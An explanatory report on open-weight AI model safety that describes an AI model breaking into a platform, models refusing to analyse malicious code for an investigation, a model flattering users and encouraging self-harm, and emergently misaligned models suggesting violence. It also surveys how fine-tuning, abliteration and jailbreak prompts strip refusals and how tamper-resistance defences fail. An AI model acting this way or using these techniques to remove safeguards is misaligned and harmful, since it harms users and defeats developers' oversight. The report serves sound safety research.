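# Safety measures for open-weight AI models that third parties fine-tune

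## What is a safety stack, and which parts travel with the weights?

A large language model is a program that turns input text into output text using billions of numbers called weights. To set the weights, the developer's computers process trillions of words and adjust the numbers little by little until the model predicts text well. A second, shorter phase of training turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions but declines some of them. The finished weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone who has the files and a large enough computer can run the model.

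Some developers keep a model's files on computers they control and sell access through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). Anthropic does this with Claude, and OpenAI with the models behind ChatGPT. Other developers publish the files. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The term implies nothing more. Many people say "open source" instead, but as Hall notes in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, the developers usually keep the training data and code to themselves. Someone who downloads such a model can change it but usually can't find out what data it was trained on.

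People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new data. Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. It takes several times the memory needed to run the model, so only well-equipped organisations attempt it with the largest models. Low-rank fine-tuning freezes the original weights and learns a small correction. It adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to a weight matrix W, and the model then runs on W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, that means training about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The correction fits in a small file that people can share separately.

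A safety stack is the full set of measures a developer uses to keep a model from causing harm. Model-level safeguards are properties of the weights, such as a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests or a gap in the model's knowledge. System-level safeguards, such as filters, usage monitoring and identity checks, operate outside the weights. When a developer publishes the weights, the model-level safeguards are included, but the system-level ones are missing unless whoever runs the model rebuilds them.

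### A closed model's stack, layer by layer

Anthropic's current top model shows the division clearly because the company sells it in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Mythos is available to organisations that apply through a verification programme. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, 5.1, states more specifically that the two have identical weights. Fable's extra protection is therefore outside the weights, and anyone who obtained Fable's weights would have Mythos. The details below come from versions 5 and 5.1, because Anthropic has described their safeguards at length.

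The safety stack begins with filtering the training data, where a developer can remove dangerous material so that the model never learns it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recommends acting this early because models learn most of their core knowledge in the first, long phase of training, and that knowledge is hard to remove later. Anthropic's system card mentions filtering only in general terms ("deduplication and classification"), so it is unclear how much hazardous text, if any, the company removed.

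The next layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. The resulting habit is part of the weights. Mythos 5.1 gives a rough idea of how well this layer works alone. It refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often. It did better on Anthropic's own website because the company places standing safety instructions (a "system prompt") before each conversation there. Those instructions are a very light system-level safeguard.

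Fable's heaviest safety layer is a set of guard models, which Anthropic calls "classifiers". These separate models check whether prompts or answers break a policy. SC Media reported in June 2026 that they work in two stages, first screening the main model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a request) and then running a separate classifier. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four bands. Fable's classifiers aim to block both prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits. The other two bands are low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign work, such as debugging. Anthropic deliberately blocks a large share of the low-risk band as a "safety margin", so a request has to look clearly harmless to get through. At launch, the classifiers for all subjects together intervened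 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, by Anthropic's count.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes what happens when a customer asks Fable for, say, code that exploits a flaw in a web server. Classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including stored memory, files and search results, so text the customer never typed can trigger a block. If they flag the request, the system reruns it on a less capable model (Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology and chemistry), tells the customer about the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Opus has its own safety systems and may also block the request. If the customer has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Programmers who use Fable through the API get a stop reason and no answer unless they have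 set up a fallback. Anthropic also charges for some refusals, in biology for example, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the classifiers.

Usage monitoring catches misuse that checks on single requests would miss. Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests that may each look innocent. This retention rule also covers customers who reach the model through another company's cloud service. A developer can thus let someone else run a closed model and still monitor its use, as long as the developer sets the terms of access.

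Monitoring is of little use without some power over the people it catches, and identity checks and bans provide that power. Anthropic vets the organisations that receive Mythos, and it can close accounts. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, contrasts this with downloaded models, where nobody can revoke access. Identity checks have limits even on a closed service. When the US government put export controls on Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, Anthropic had to shut out foreign nationals but could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

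That suspension is also the best recent example of the last layer, patching and withdrawal. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had used prompts to bypass Fable's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding, and restored access on 1 July. Anthropic's own tests found that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the danger may well have been slight. Still, the company withdrew the model from every user, fixed its safeguards and restored it in under three weeks, without any customer having to install anything.

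Even with these measures, a closed model's safety stack can fail. A bug bounty found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, in over 1,000 hours of testing before launch. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief testing window, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule them out. The company says it aims to make such jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can notice and respond in time. That is the fair standard of comparison for open models, and meeting it depends heavily on the layers that need the developer's continued involvement.

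### What comes with the download

| Layer | Where it sits | What happens to it on release |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Weights, as missing knowledge | In the download |
| Refusal training | Weights, as trained behaviour | In the download |
| Guard models on input and output | Separate software | The developer can supply them separately; the deployer decides whether to run them |
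| Usage monitoring | The operator's servers and logs | The developer's monitoring exists only while it runs the model; a host or deployer can set up its own |
| Identity checks and bans | Customer accounts | The developer's checks exist only while it runs the model; a host or deployer can check its own customers |
| Patching and withdrawal | The running service | Enforceable only while the developer runs the model; afterwards it can offer a new version, which nobody has to adopt |

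Fine-tuning can weaken any safety measure in the downloaded weights, whether by intent or by accident. A developer can also publish a guard model on the same day as the main model. Casper and colleagues consider such tools very valuable to release, but anyone who runs the model can trivially disable them, usually by not starting the filter.

The safeguard in the bottom row of the table differs from the others because the people running a downloaded model cannot fully restore it, however willing they are. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. When Casper and colleagues wrote, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was being downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging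 Face, the best-known public repository for models. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have posted a corrected model and taken down the old one, but every existing copy would have kept working. Taking down a model can make it much harder to get, but people who already have copies can share them again.

The developer therefore decides only once whether to release a model, based on what it knows at the time. If someone finds an easier way to remove the model's refusals a year later, or the model turns out to be better at something dangerous than the tests suggested, the developer can do little beyond warning people.

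### The parties, and three cases

One company often does nearly everything for a closed model, but several parties share the work for an open one. The developer trains the model and publishes the weights. A modifier fine-tunes it or otherwise changes it. A host runs or fine-tunes models for customers on its own computers. A deployer puts the model into use for others, and the end user is the person who types the question. For example, a small software firm might download gpt-oss-120b, fine-tune it on appointment calls, rent a host's computers to run it, and sell the result to dental clinics as a booking assistant. OpenAI is the developer in this case, though it may never learn that the others exist. The firm is the modifier, the clinics are deployers (arguably the firm is one too), and the patients are end users.

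Casper and colleagues point out that open models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution across jurisdictions, and that any single participant can introduce harmful behaviour. Such a long chain also makes it harder to say who is accountable for harm, which is partly a legal question.

Whether a developer can extend its safety stack to these people depends on what they want. Three cases cover most of the ground.

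The first is the willing deployer, a company that wants safeguards and would use them. For this company the answer is mostly yes. It doesn't matter that a filter is easy to disable if nobody wants to disable it, and the deployer can keep its own logs, check its own customers and install new versions as they appear. It also controls things that the developer of an open model can't, such as the permissions an AI agent receives and the isolated computing environments in which it runs. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face gave Hall both examples when he said that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model. But the deployer sees only its own traffic. A booking-assistant firm has a few thousand conversations and may have no one on staff to read them, whereas Anthropic can see attacks across all its customers' traffic and fix a vulnerability for everyone at once.

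An accidental modifier fine-tunes a model for some ordinary purpose and loses safeguards without noticing. Casper and colleagues list both benign and hostile fine-tuning among the changes that have brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe as released. This modifier would accept help as readily as the willing deployer does, but doesn't know that anything needs fixing. The stack can be extended here too, but only if somebody tests the model again after the change or a filter outside the weights is already running. A filter that reads only text works the same whatever has happened to the model, but a screen of internal activations, like the first stage of Fable's, depends on the weights, so the modifier would have to check that it still works.

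Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. But not everyone who wants fewer refusals means harm. Hall reports that after an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's platform in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

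Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards can leave out every layer that is supplied separately from the weights. Only the safeguards in the weights remain, and Casper and colleagues expect that these won't be permanent either, because a person can undo them in any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data. At most, a developer can hope to make removal onerous. Protection is somewhat better if the person has to rent a host's computers to do the fine-tuning, because the host can notice and refuse.

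## How does fine-tuning remove a model's safeguards?

Fine-tuning can easily remove a model's refusal behavior because the model learns it late and only shallowly. By the time refusal training starts, the model has already learned chemistry, programming, law and much else, including things that could help someone do harm, and refusal training doesn't remove that knowledge.

Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights to make the answers in new data more likely. For each example, the computer calculates −log p(answer | prompt), which is small when the model already gives the answer a high probability, and it changes the weights to reduce the total. Suppose the firm with the dental booking assistant fine-tunes on appointment calls. None of the calls contains a request for ransomware, so the total is the same whether or not the model would still refuse one. If the weights that support refusal are also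 useful for booking appointments, training will change them, and the calculation includes no penalty for weakening refusal.

Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) suggests that it is one reason fine-tuning weakens safeguards. The paper suggests another is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, since data made up entirely of helpful answers may teach the model to comply in general. Safeguards may also be easy to remove because safety training mainly affects the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer, according to an analysis cited in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026). If so, a small change in how the model opens its replies may be enough to keep it from refusing.

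### Losing safeguards by accident

Qi and colleagues supplied the early evidence by fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's API. They gave each fine-tuned model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. Their "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers with the worst grade.

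One pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a widely used collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised that rate from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though nobody had put anything harmful in the data. Malware and fraud were among the categories where safety declined most. Mixing a few hundred examples of refusal into the training data lowered the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to around 20%, but the rate was about the same with a thousand.

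Fine-tuning on specialist data can also weaken a model's safeguards. *SafeCOMM* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama-2 on telecommunications material raised its rate of harmful answers on one test from 5.0% to 36.7%. Two other models had rates above 70%. They had undergone continued pretraining, which is further training on large amounts of raw text from the field, and had received no safety training afterwards.

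Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, also found that harmless fine-tuning lowers safety, but their measurements varied surprisingly widely when they made changes to the set-up that should hardly have mattered. A modifier who tests a fine-tuned model once and sees a small drop or none therefore has weaker evidence than it seems that the safeguards are largely intact.

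### Fine-tuned models in public use

Most of these experiments use models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves. Fewer studies measure models that other people made and published, and their results are more mixed.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reports the broadest recent audit. It compares 11 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, all with one to two billion parameters (weights), with the official models they came from. The 15 benchmarks measure willingness to help with harm in general and with cyberattacks, acceptance of harmless requests, and general ability. The table gives the changes for five of the models, in percentage points. On every benchmark, a minus sign means that the fine-tuned model did worse than the official one.

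| Model | Declining harmful requests | Declining cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama) | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 |
| code-instruct (Llama) | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama) | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (Qwen) | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 |

Some models became much less safe and others safer, though the safest-looking one in the table also refused far more harmless requests. Han and Takahashi conclude that the damage is systematic but is "not a uniform safety collapse". That may slightly overstate the loss of safety, which was less consistent than the loss of general ability. Their average safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama group includes Meta's own base model, which never had assistant training. The average loss for the seven actual fine-tunes is 3.1 points, and the four Qwen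 models were on average marginally safer than their parent.

The audit's sample isn't representative of what people download, because the researchers favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some that their makers had intended to be unsafe. But the audit does show that a model's stated purpose is a poor guide to its safety. Two coding models in the table lost very different amounts of safety, and a deployer could not have told from their makers' published descriptions which had lost more.

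Larger models fine-tuned for medicine also vary in how much safety they lose. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese conversations, compares two II-Medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 at 8 billion parameters and from 6.40 to 4.85 at 32 billion. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares two medical versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the original. On its measure of unsafe responses, the original scored 1.6, UltraMedical scored 61.2, and the other medical version scored 4.8.

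However, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that safety consistently improved in UltraMedical and declined in three other medical families, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. The earlier test of UltraMedical used high-risk medical questions, while this one concerned the control of a care robot, so perhaps both results are right and the training weakened one kind of caution while strengthening another. If so, a hospital choosing a model would need to test it on the task it will perform.

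### Removing safeguards on purpose

Refusals are much easier to remove deliberately. In the 2023 study, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 on ten harmful examples, which cost under 20 cents for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, and Llama-2's rose from 0.3% to 50.0%. The models also complied with kinds of harmful request that the ten examples hadn't covered.

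For some years afterwards, it was hard to tell how general this was because each research group used its own attacks, models and measures. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test in *TAMPERBENCH*. They collected 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, none larger than about 8 billion parameters. The set included base models and finished assistants, as well as five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences against tampering.

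The study subjected the models to nine kinds of tampering. Two imitate accidental loss of safeguards by training on harmless data, one with full fine-tuning and one with low-rank fine-tuning. Two more use the same methods with harmful data. One fine-tunes on harmful data in several languages, and three combine training on harmful data with techniques from jailbreak prompts. The last disturbs the model's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights.

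Because a determined attacker would try more than once, the researchers ran an automatic search of 40 trials with different training settings for each pairing of a model with a kind of tampering, and kept the most harmful outcome. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, an automated grader that scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 based on how fully the answers comply and how specific and convincing they are. They counted a result only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than 10% of its original value.

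All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models. Plain fine-tuning on harmful data came within 0.03 of the most effective method, so an attacker doesn't need a sophisticated technique. The five added defences made little difference to the worst case. The best one lowered the score by 0.12, but the model with that defence had already dropped from about 0.45 to 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack. Because the cap is relative to each model's own starting point, an attacker only had to preserve the capability that remained.

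Harmless fine-tuning also did damage, though far less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after the two harmless kinds of fine-tuning and 0.85 after the malicious kinds. The 0.35 probably overstates the damage a typical well-meaning modifier would do, because the 40-trial search selected the most harmful settings, while a modifier would normally choose the ones that worked best for the task.

The cap matters because fine-tuning can easily destroy a model's general ability along with its refusals. When the researchers ran the search without a cap, full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Such a model may earn a high harm score by agreeing to anything in a confident tone, yet be little use to anyone planning an attack. Under the 10% cap, the same model must score at least about 53%. A looser cap of 20% gave higher harm scores, with the largest increases in two of the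 small Qwen models. The cap helps make the harm scores credible, but it shouldn't be read as a limit on what attackers will do, because an actual attacker might accept a larger loss if the model kept the one skill that mattered.

Two omissions affect how widely the study's result applies. First, the main experiment tested only small models. Hossain and colleagues tried a few attacks on larger ones and got scores of 0.86 and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. These scores suggest that size offers no protection, but they cover only two models. Second, the study covers only refusal. It did not test models whose developers filtered dangerous knowledge out of the training data, and removing refusals would not by itself enable such a model to give good answers. StrongREJECT has a related weakness, because a convincing answer may still be wrong.

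### What lies under the refusals in larger models

For that reason it helps to measure knowledge and willingness separately. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, did this for Llama-3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. To measure knowledge they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but test background relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. To measure willingness they wrote openly dangerous questions and counted how often the model complied. They then multiplied the two:

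effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the difference in this number before and after someone removes the safeguards.

Removing the safeguards raised compliance with harmful requests from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%, while accuracy on the biology questions stayed about the same. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. If a model's score is its compliance rate multiplied by its accuracy, these two models would score 0.03 and 0.04 at 5% compliance, but 0.52 and 0.81 at 95%. A developer who tests only models with their refusals intact would therefore see little change as the models get larger, even though the score a malicious user could get by removing the safeguards rises.

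This and the results for the few large models in *TAMPERBENCH* suggest that fine-tuning removes refusals about equally well from large and small models, and that larger models are more dangerous afterward because they are more capable. I would not rely heavily on the exact numbers, though.

The study covers two model families. Guessing alone gives a score of 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. Multiplying the two measures also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, which may overstate its accuracy on the dangerous ones.

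Fine-tuning lowered the quality of the models' answers to open-ended trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops in the larger models. The multiple-choice scores did not show this decline. Abliteration, which edits a model's internals instead of retraining it, also removed refusals but left answer quality about the same. The drop after fine-tuning is a reason for some caution about the 10% cap, which also relies on a multiple-choice test. Hossain and colleagues did find that when MMLU-Pro scores fell by a tenth or more, scores on four other tests usually fell that much too, but the other scores could still fall that much when the MMLU-Pro score doesn't.

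### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a different kind of damage, which they called emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from lost refusal. A model that has lost its refusals does harmful things when asked, whereas an emergently misaligned one may suggest violence to someone who wants to earn money quickly. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the misalignment rate in the original study was 20% on eight questions chosen after the fact and 6% on the 48 questions fixed in advance.

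Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They got the same effect by fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They then compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that breaks activations down into separate patterns, many of which people can interpret. One pattern, which is strongest in text that quotes morally dubious characters, had become more active. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models made such answers less frequent.

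One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many sorts of character from its early training text. Fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens a malicious character, because that character makes such advice more likely, and the model then picks up the character's other habits too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found supporting evidence in four open-weight models and traced the patterns involved back to web stories about villains and domination. Domingues and colleagues note rival explanations, such as the intent that the data implies or properties of the training process, and nobody has yet compared the explanations on the same models and data.

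Estimates of how often this misalignment occurs in open models depend heavily on the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and also on secure code so that they could subtract the degradation that any fine-tuning causes. Only two models became misaligned in each of two runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice affected all 12, but some of the test questions were about safety and harm, so part of that result is the models doing what they had just been trained to do. In the code experiments, models had typically learned 93% of the task before the misalignment appeared, and stopping early often prevented it. With medical advice, stopping early could not prevent it without giving up more than a tenth of the task.

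To avoid overlap between training and test questions, Domingues and colleagues left out test questions on the training subject. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, while models fine-tuned on matching harmless answers stayed near zero. Ministral also lost general ability, which may account for part of its score, and Qwen's unusual architecture may have limited which parts of the model the low-rank fine-tuning could change.

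Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, they saw no clear link with size. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they couldn't have seen a jump above 200 billion, but a 14-billion-parameter model was at the top of the list, which makes size a poor guide below that level. They used one training run per combination, so chance may have affected the ranking of individual models.

Emergent misalignment is probably the smaller worry for the booking-assistant firm. The experiments mostly use data that researchers deliberately made bad, and in large proportions. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, while for code, three quarters of the examples had to be bad. Ordinary human-written data produced broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The misalignment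 was also easy to reverse, at least in GPT-4o, where 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate to 0.1%. A firm that trains on unchecked advice from the web has more reason to worry than one that trains on its own appointment calls.

A modifier needs two kinds of test to catch both kinds of damage. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergently misaligned models gave harmful answers to harmless questions, while their answers to harmful questions stayed largely the same. Such a model could therefore pass the usual check, a list of dangerous requests that it ought to refuse. The standard harmless questions can also miss damage. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, models fine-tuned on insecure code scored zero for misalignment on Betley's original eight questions but had become measurably more discriminatory.

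## Can safeguards be built to survive fine-tuning?

Developers can make safeguards slower to remove, but nobody has yet shown one that holds against a person who has the weights and keeps trying to remove it. The most durable results come from models that were never trained on the dangerous material.

A safeguard meant to survive fine-tuning must keep the model safe after somebody fine-tunes it and leave the model useful before that. Without the second requirement, a developer could get perfect resistance by overwriting the weights with noise. More resistance is only worth having up to a point, because someone who can afford to train a comparable model from scratch doesn't need the developer's weights. Researchers therefore leave that attacker out and ask how much harder a safeguard can make tampering. They usually measure this in fine-tuning steps, each of which is one update of the weights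 computed from a small batch of examples.

### Training against a simulated attacker

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) describes Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method that runs one training loop inside another. Unlike ordinary refusal training, which shapes a model's current behavior, TAR is meant to shape how the model behaves after an attack.

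They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave it a conventional safeguard that fine-tuning could easily remove. The inner loop then simulates an attacker: it copies the weights and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps. The outer loop does the defending. It measures how safe the attacked copy still is, estimates which change to the original weights would have left the copy safer, makes that change and discards the copy. For hazardous knowledge the researchers ran the outer loop 750 times, drawing the simulated attacks from several kinds of data. In symbols, they looked for the weights θ that minimise

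λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the attacks. L_TR is small when the attacked copy is still safe. L_retain is small when the model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal activations on that text stay close to those of the starting model. The two λ values weight L_TR and L_retain, 4 to 1 in the biology experiments.

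Calculating exactly how a change to the original weights would affect the weights after 64 steps of fine-tuning would take a lot of computation. TAR therefore approximates the effect by assuming that any small change to the original weights shifts the attacked copy's weights by the same amount.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When the researchers tried to maximize the attacker's own training loss, it exploded during the first few steps of each attack and then quickly fell again. For hazardous knowledge, they instead rewarded uncertainty, pushing the attacked copy's predictions about hazardous text towards uniform guessing. This held back the simulated attacker over all 64 steps. For refusals, they used a loss that rewards the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

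They then tested the finished models with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject, each 500 steps long by default. The table shows the average percentage of WMDP questions the models answered correctly after the attacks, and their general knowledge scores before any attack. Guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | WMDP after attacks: no defence | Best other method | TAR | General knowledge: no defence | TAR |
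|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

These results were much better than any earlier method's, but general knowledge fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, which is a lot for a developer whose model competes with others on such scores. Despite the good averages, the safeguard clearly failed against four of the 26 biology attacks, which brought accuracy back to 60% or more. Tamirisa and colleagues report that resistance varied against low-rank fine-tuning and against some learning rates (the size of each update) not used in the simulated attacks.

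TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts still succeeded about 64% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. The model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Models meant to break when retrained

Other designs let harmful training go ahead but try to make the resulting model useless. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) calls this strategy "self-destruction" and describes three recent versions.

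SEAM trains the model until the gradients for harmful and ordinary answers point in opposing directions, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. A gradient is the direction in weight space that increases a loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If the cosine reached −1, any small step that made the model better at harmful answers would make it worse at ordinary ones. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful training and trains the resulting model to answer general conversation with a fixed error token. SDD trains the model to give fluent but irrelevant replies to harmful requests, in the hope that undoing this habit will also damage its ability to follow instructions.

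The collapse can be mild. When Zloczower and colleagues fine-tuned a CTRAP version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, its harmfulness on the StrongREJECT scale rose from 0.03 to 0.52, while its general accuracy fell only from 57% to 50%, a loss an attacker might well accept.

A self-destructing model could also break when a legitimate user fine-tunes it. For example, a security firm's malware reports look somewhat like an attacker's training data, and the safeguard may not distinguish between them.

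### How the defences fare in other hands

Casper and colleagues compared what defence papers report with what other researchers found when they attacked the same kinds of method. The papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues put the state of the art in outside tests at only several hundred steps. The difference in units explains part of this gap, but not all of it. A step usually covers several examples, so at 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples take 625 steps.

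TAR is the best-documented case. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and retrained the model on hazardous biology at five learning rates. At the lowest rate, accuracy was still 31% after 510 steps. At the other four, it rose from 29% to above 60% within an average of 66 to 126 steps. That was slower than with ELM, a method designed only to remove knowledge, which failed in 20 to 33 steps at the same four rates. But it was still far short of the 500 steps that TAR withstood in most of its developers' own tests. An earlier retest by Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and others also cast doubt on the original claims for TAR and a method called RepNoise. According to Zloczower and colleagues, changing the random seed, the training software or the data was enough to overturn the conclusions.

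Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, found a different fault, low general accuracy. They fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps. Every 100 steps, they scored each model by multiplying the share of hazardous biology questions it got wrong by its average accuracy on three general tests. The TAR model scored lowest, behind an undefended Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. It got about 92% of the hazardous questions wrong, but its general accuracy averaged 14%. Guessing would get roughly a quarter of the hazardous questions right, so the model was probably not giving usable answers at all. The tests had only 100 questions each, but a collapse that large is unlikely to be noise.

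The two retests disagree about how TAR fails, possibly because the groups tested different versions and trained them differently. Hossain and colleagues, who built the common test described earlier, see a "crisis" of reproducible evaluation in the field, and the disagreement over TAR is a fair example.

Zloczower and colleagues examined 15 defences for a more general reason why they fail, and found that each protects against only a limited range of attacks. Some hold only while the weights stay within a certain distance of the released ones. Others, including TAR, prepare the model for a short simulated attack. The developer has to choose the defence before release, but the attacker then chooses how long to train, and enough training can move the weights outside the region that the defence covers.

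One test applied six defences to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on harmful data for 3,375 steps at each of three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

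The one combination that held was Zephyr with a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. But that version of Zephyr started with a general accuracy of 43%, against 66% for the undefended model. Each run used a single random seed, and TAR and SEAM weren't among the six defences tested. Even so, 72 out of 72 is hard to attribute to chance, and the attack was simple and wasn't adapted to each defence.

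### Tampering that involves no training

TAR and SEAM are both built on the assumption that an attacker will fine-tune the model. But if the model already has the harmful knowledge, the attacker only needs to get past its refusals. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two simple methods that require no training, one of them abliteration. Against models with TAR or SEAM, attack success rates rose from below 10% in most cases to between 16% and 96%.

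Both defences did badly, but SEAM did worse than TAR. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, abliteration succeeded against SEAM on 73% to 96% of harmful requests, depending on the test, and against TAR on 26% to 62%. Kuo and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked, which favours the attacker. But ten variants chosen in advance achieved, on average, 85% of the full success rate. Kuo and colleagues also propose an addition to the training, but it lowers the success rates by only 10% to 20%.

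*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, reports much the same outcome for three other open models. One had a self-destructive safeguard and another had been trained for safety from the earliest phase, but harmful responses still rose substantially. A developer who tests a new defence only against fine-tuning could therefore miss the easiest way around it.

### Leaving the knowledge out

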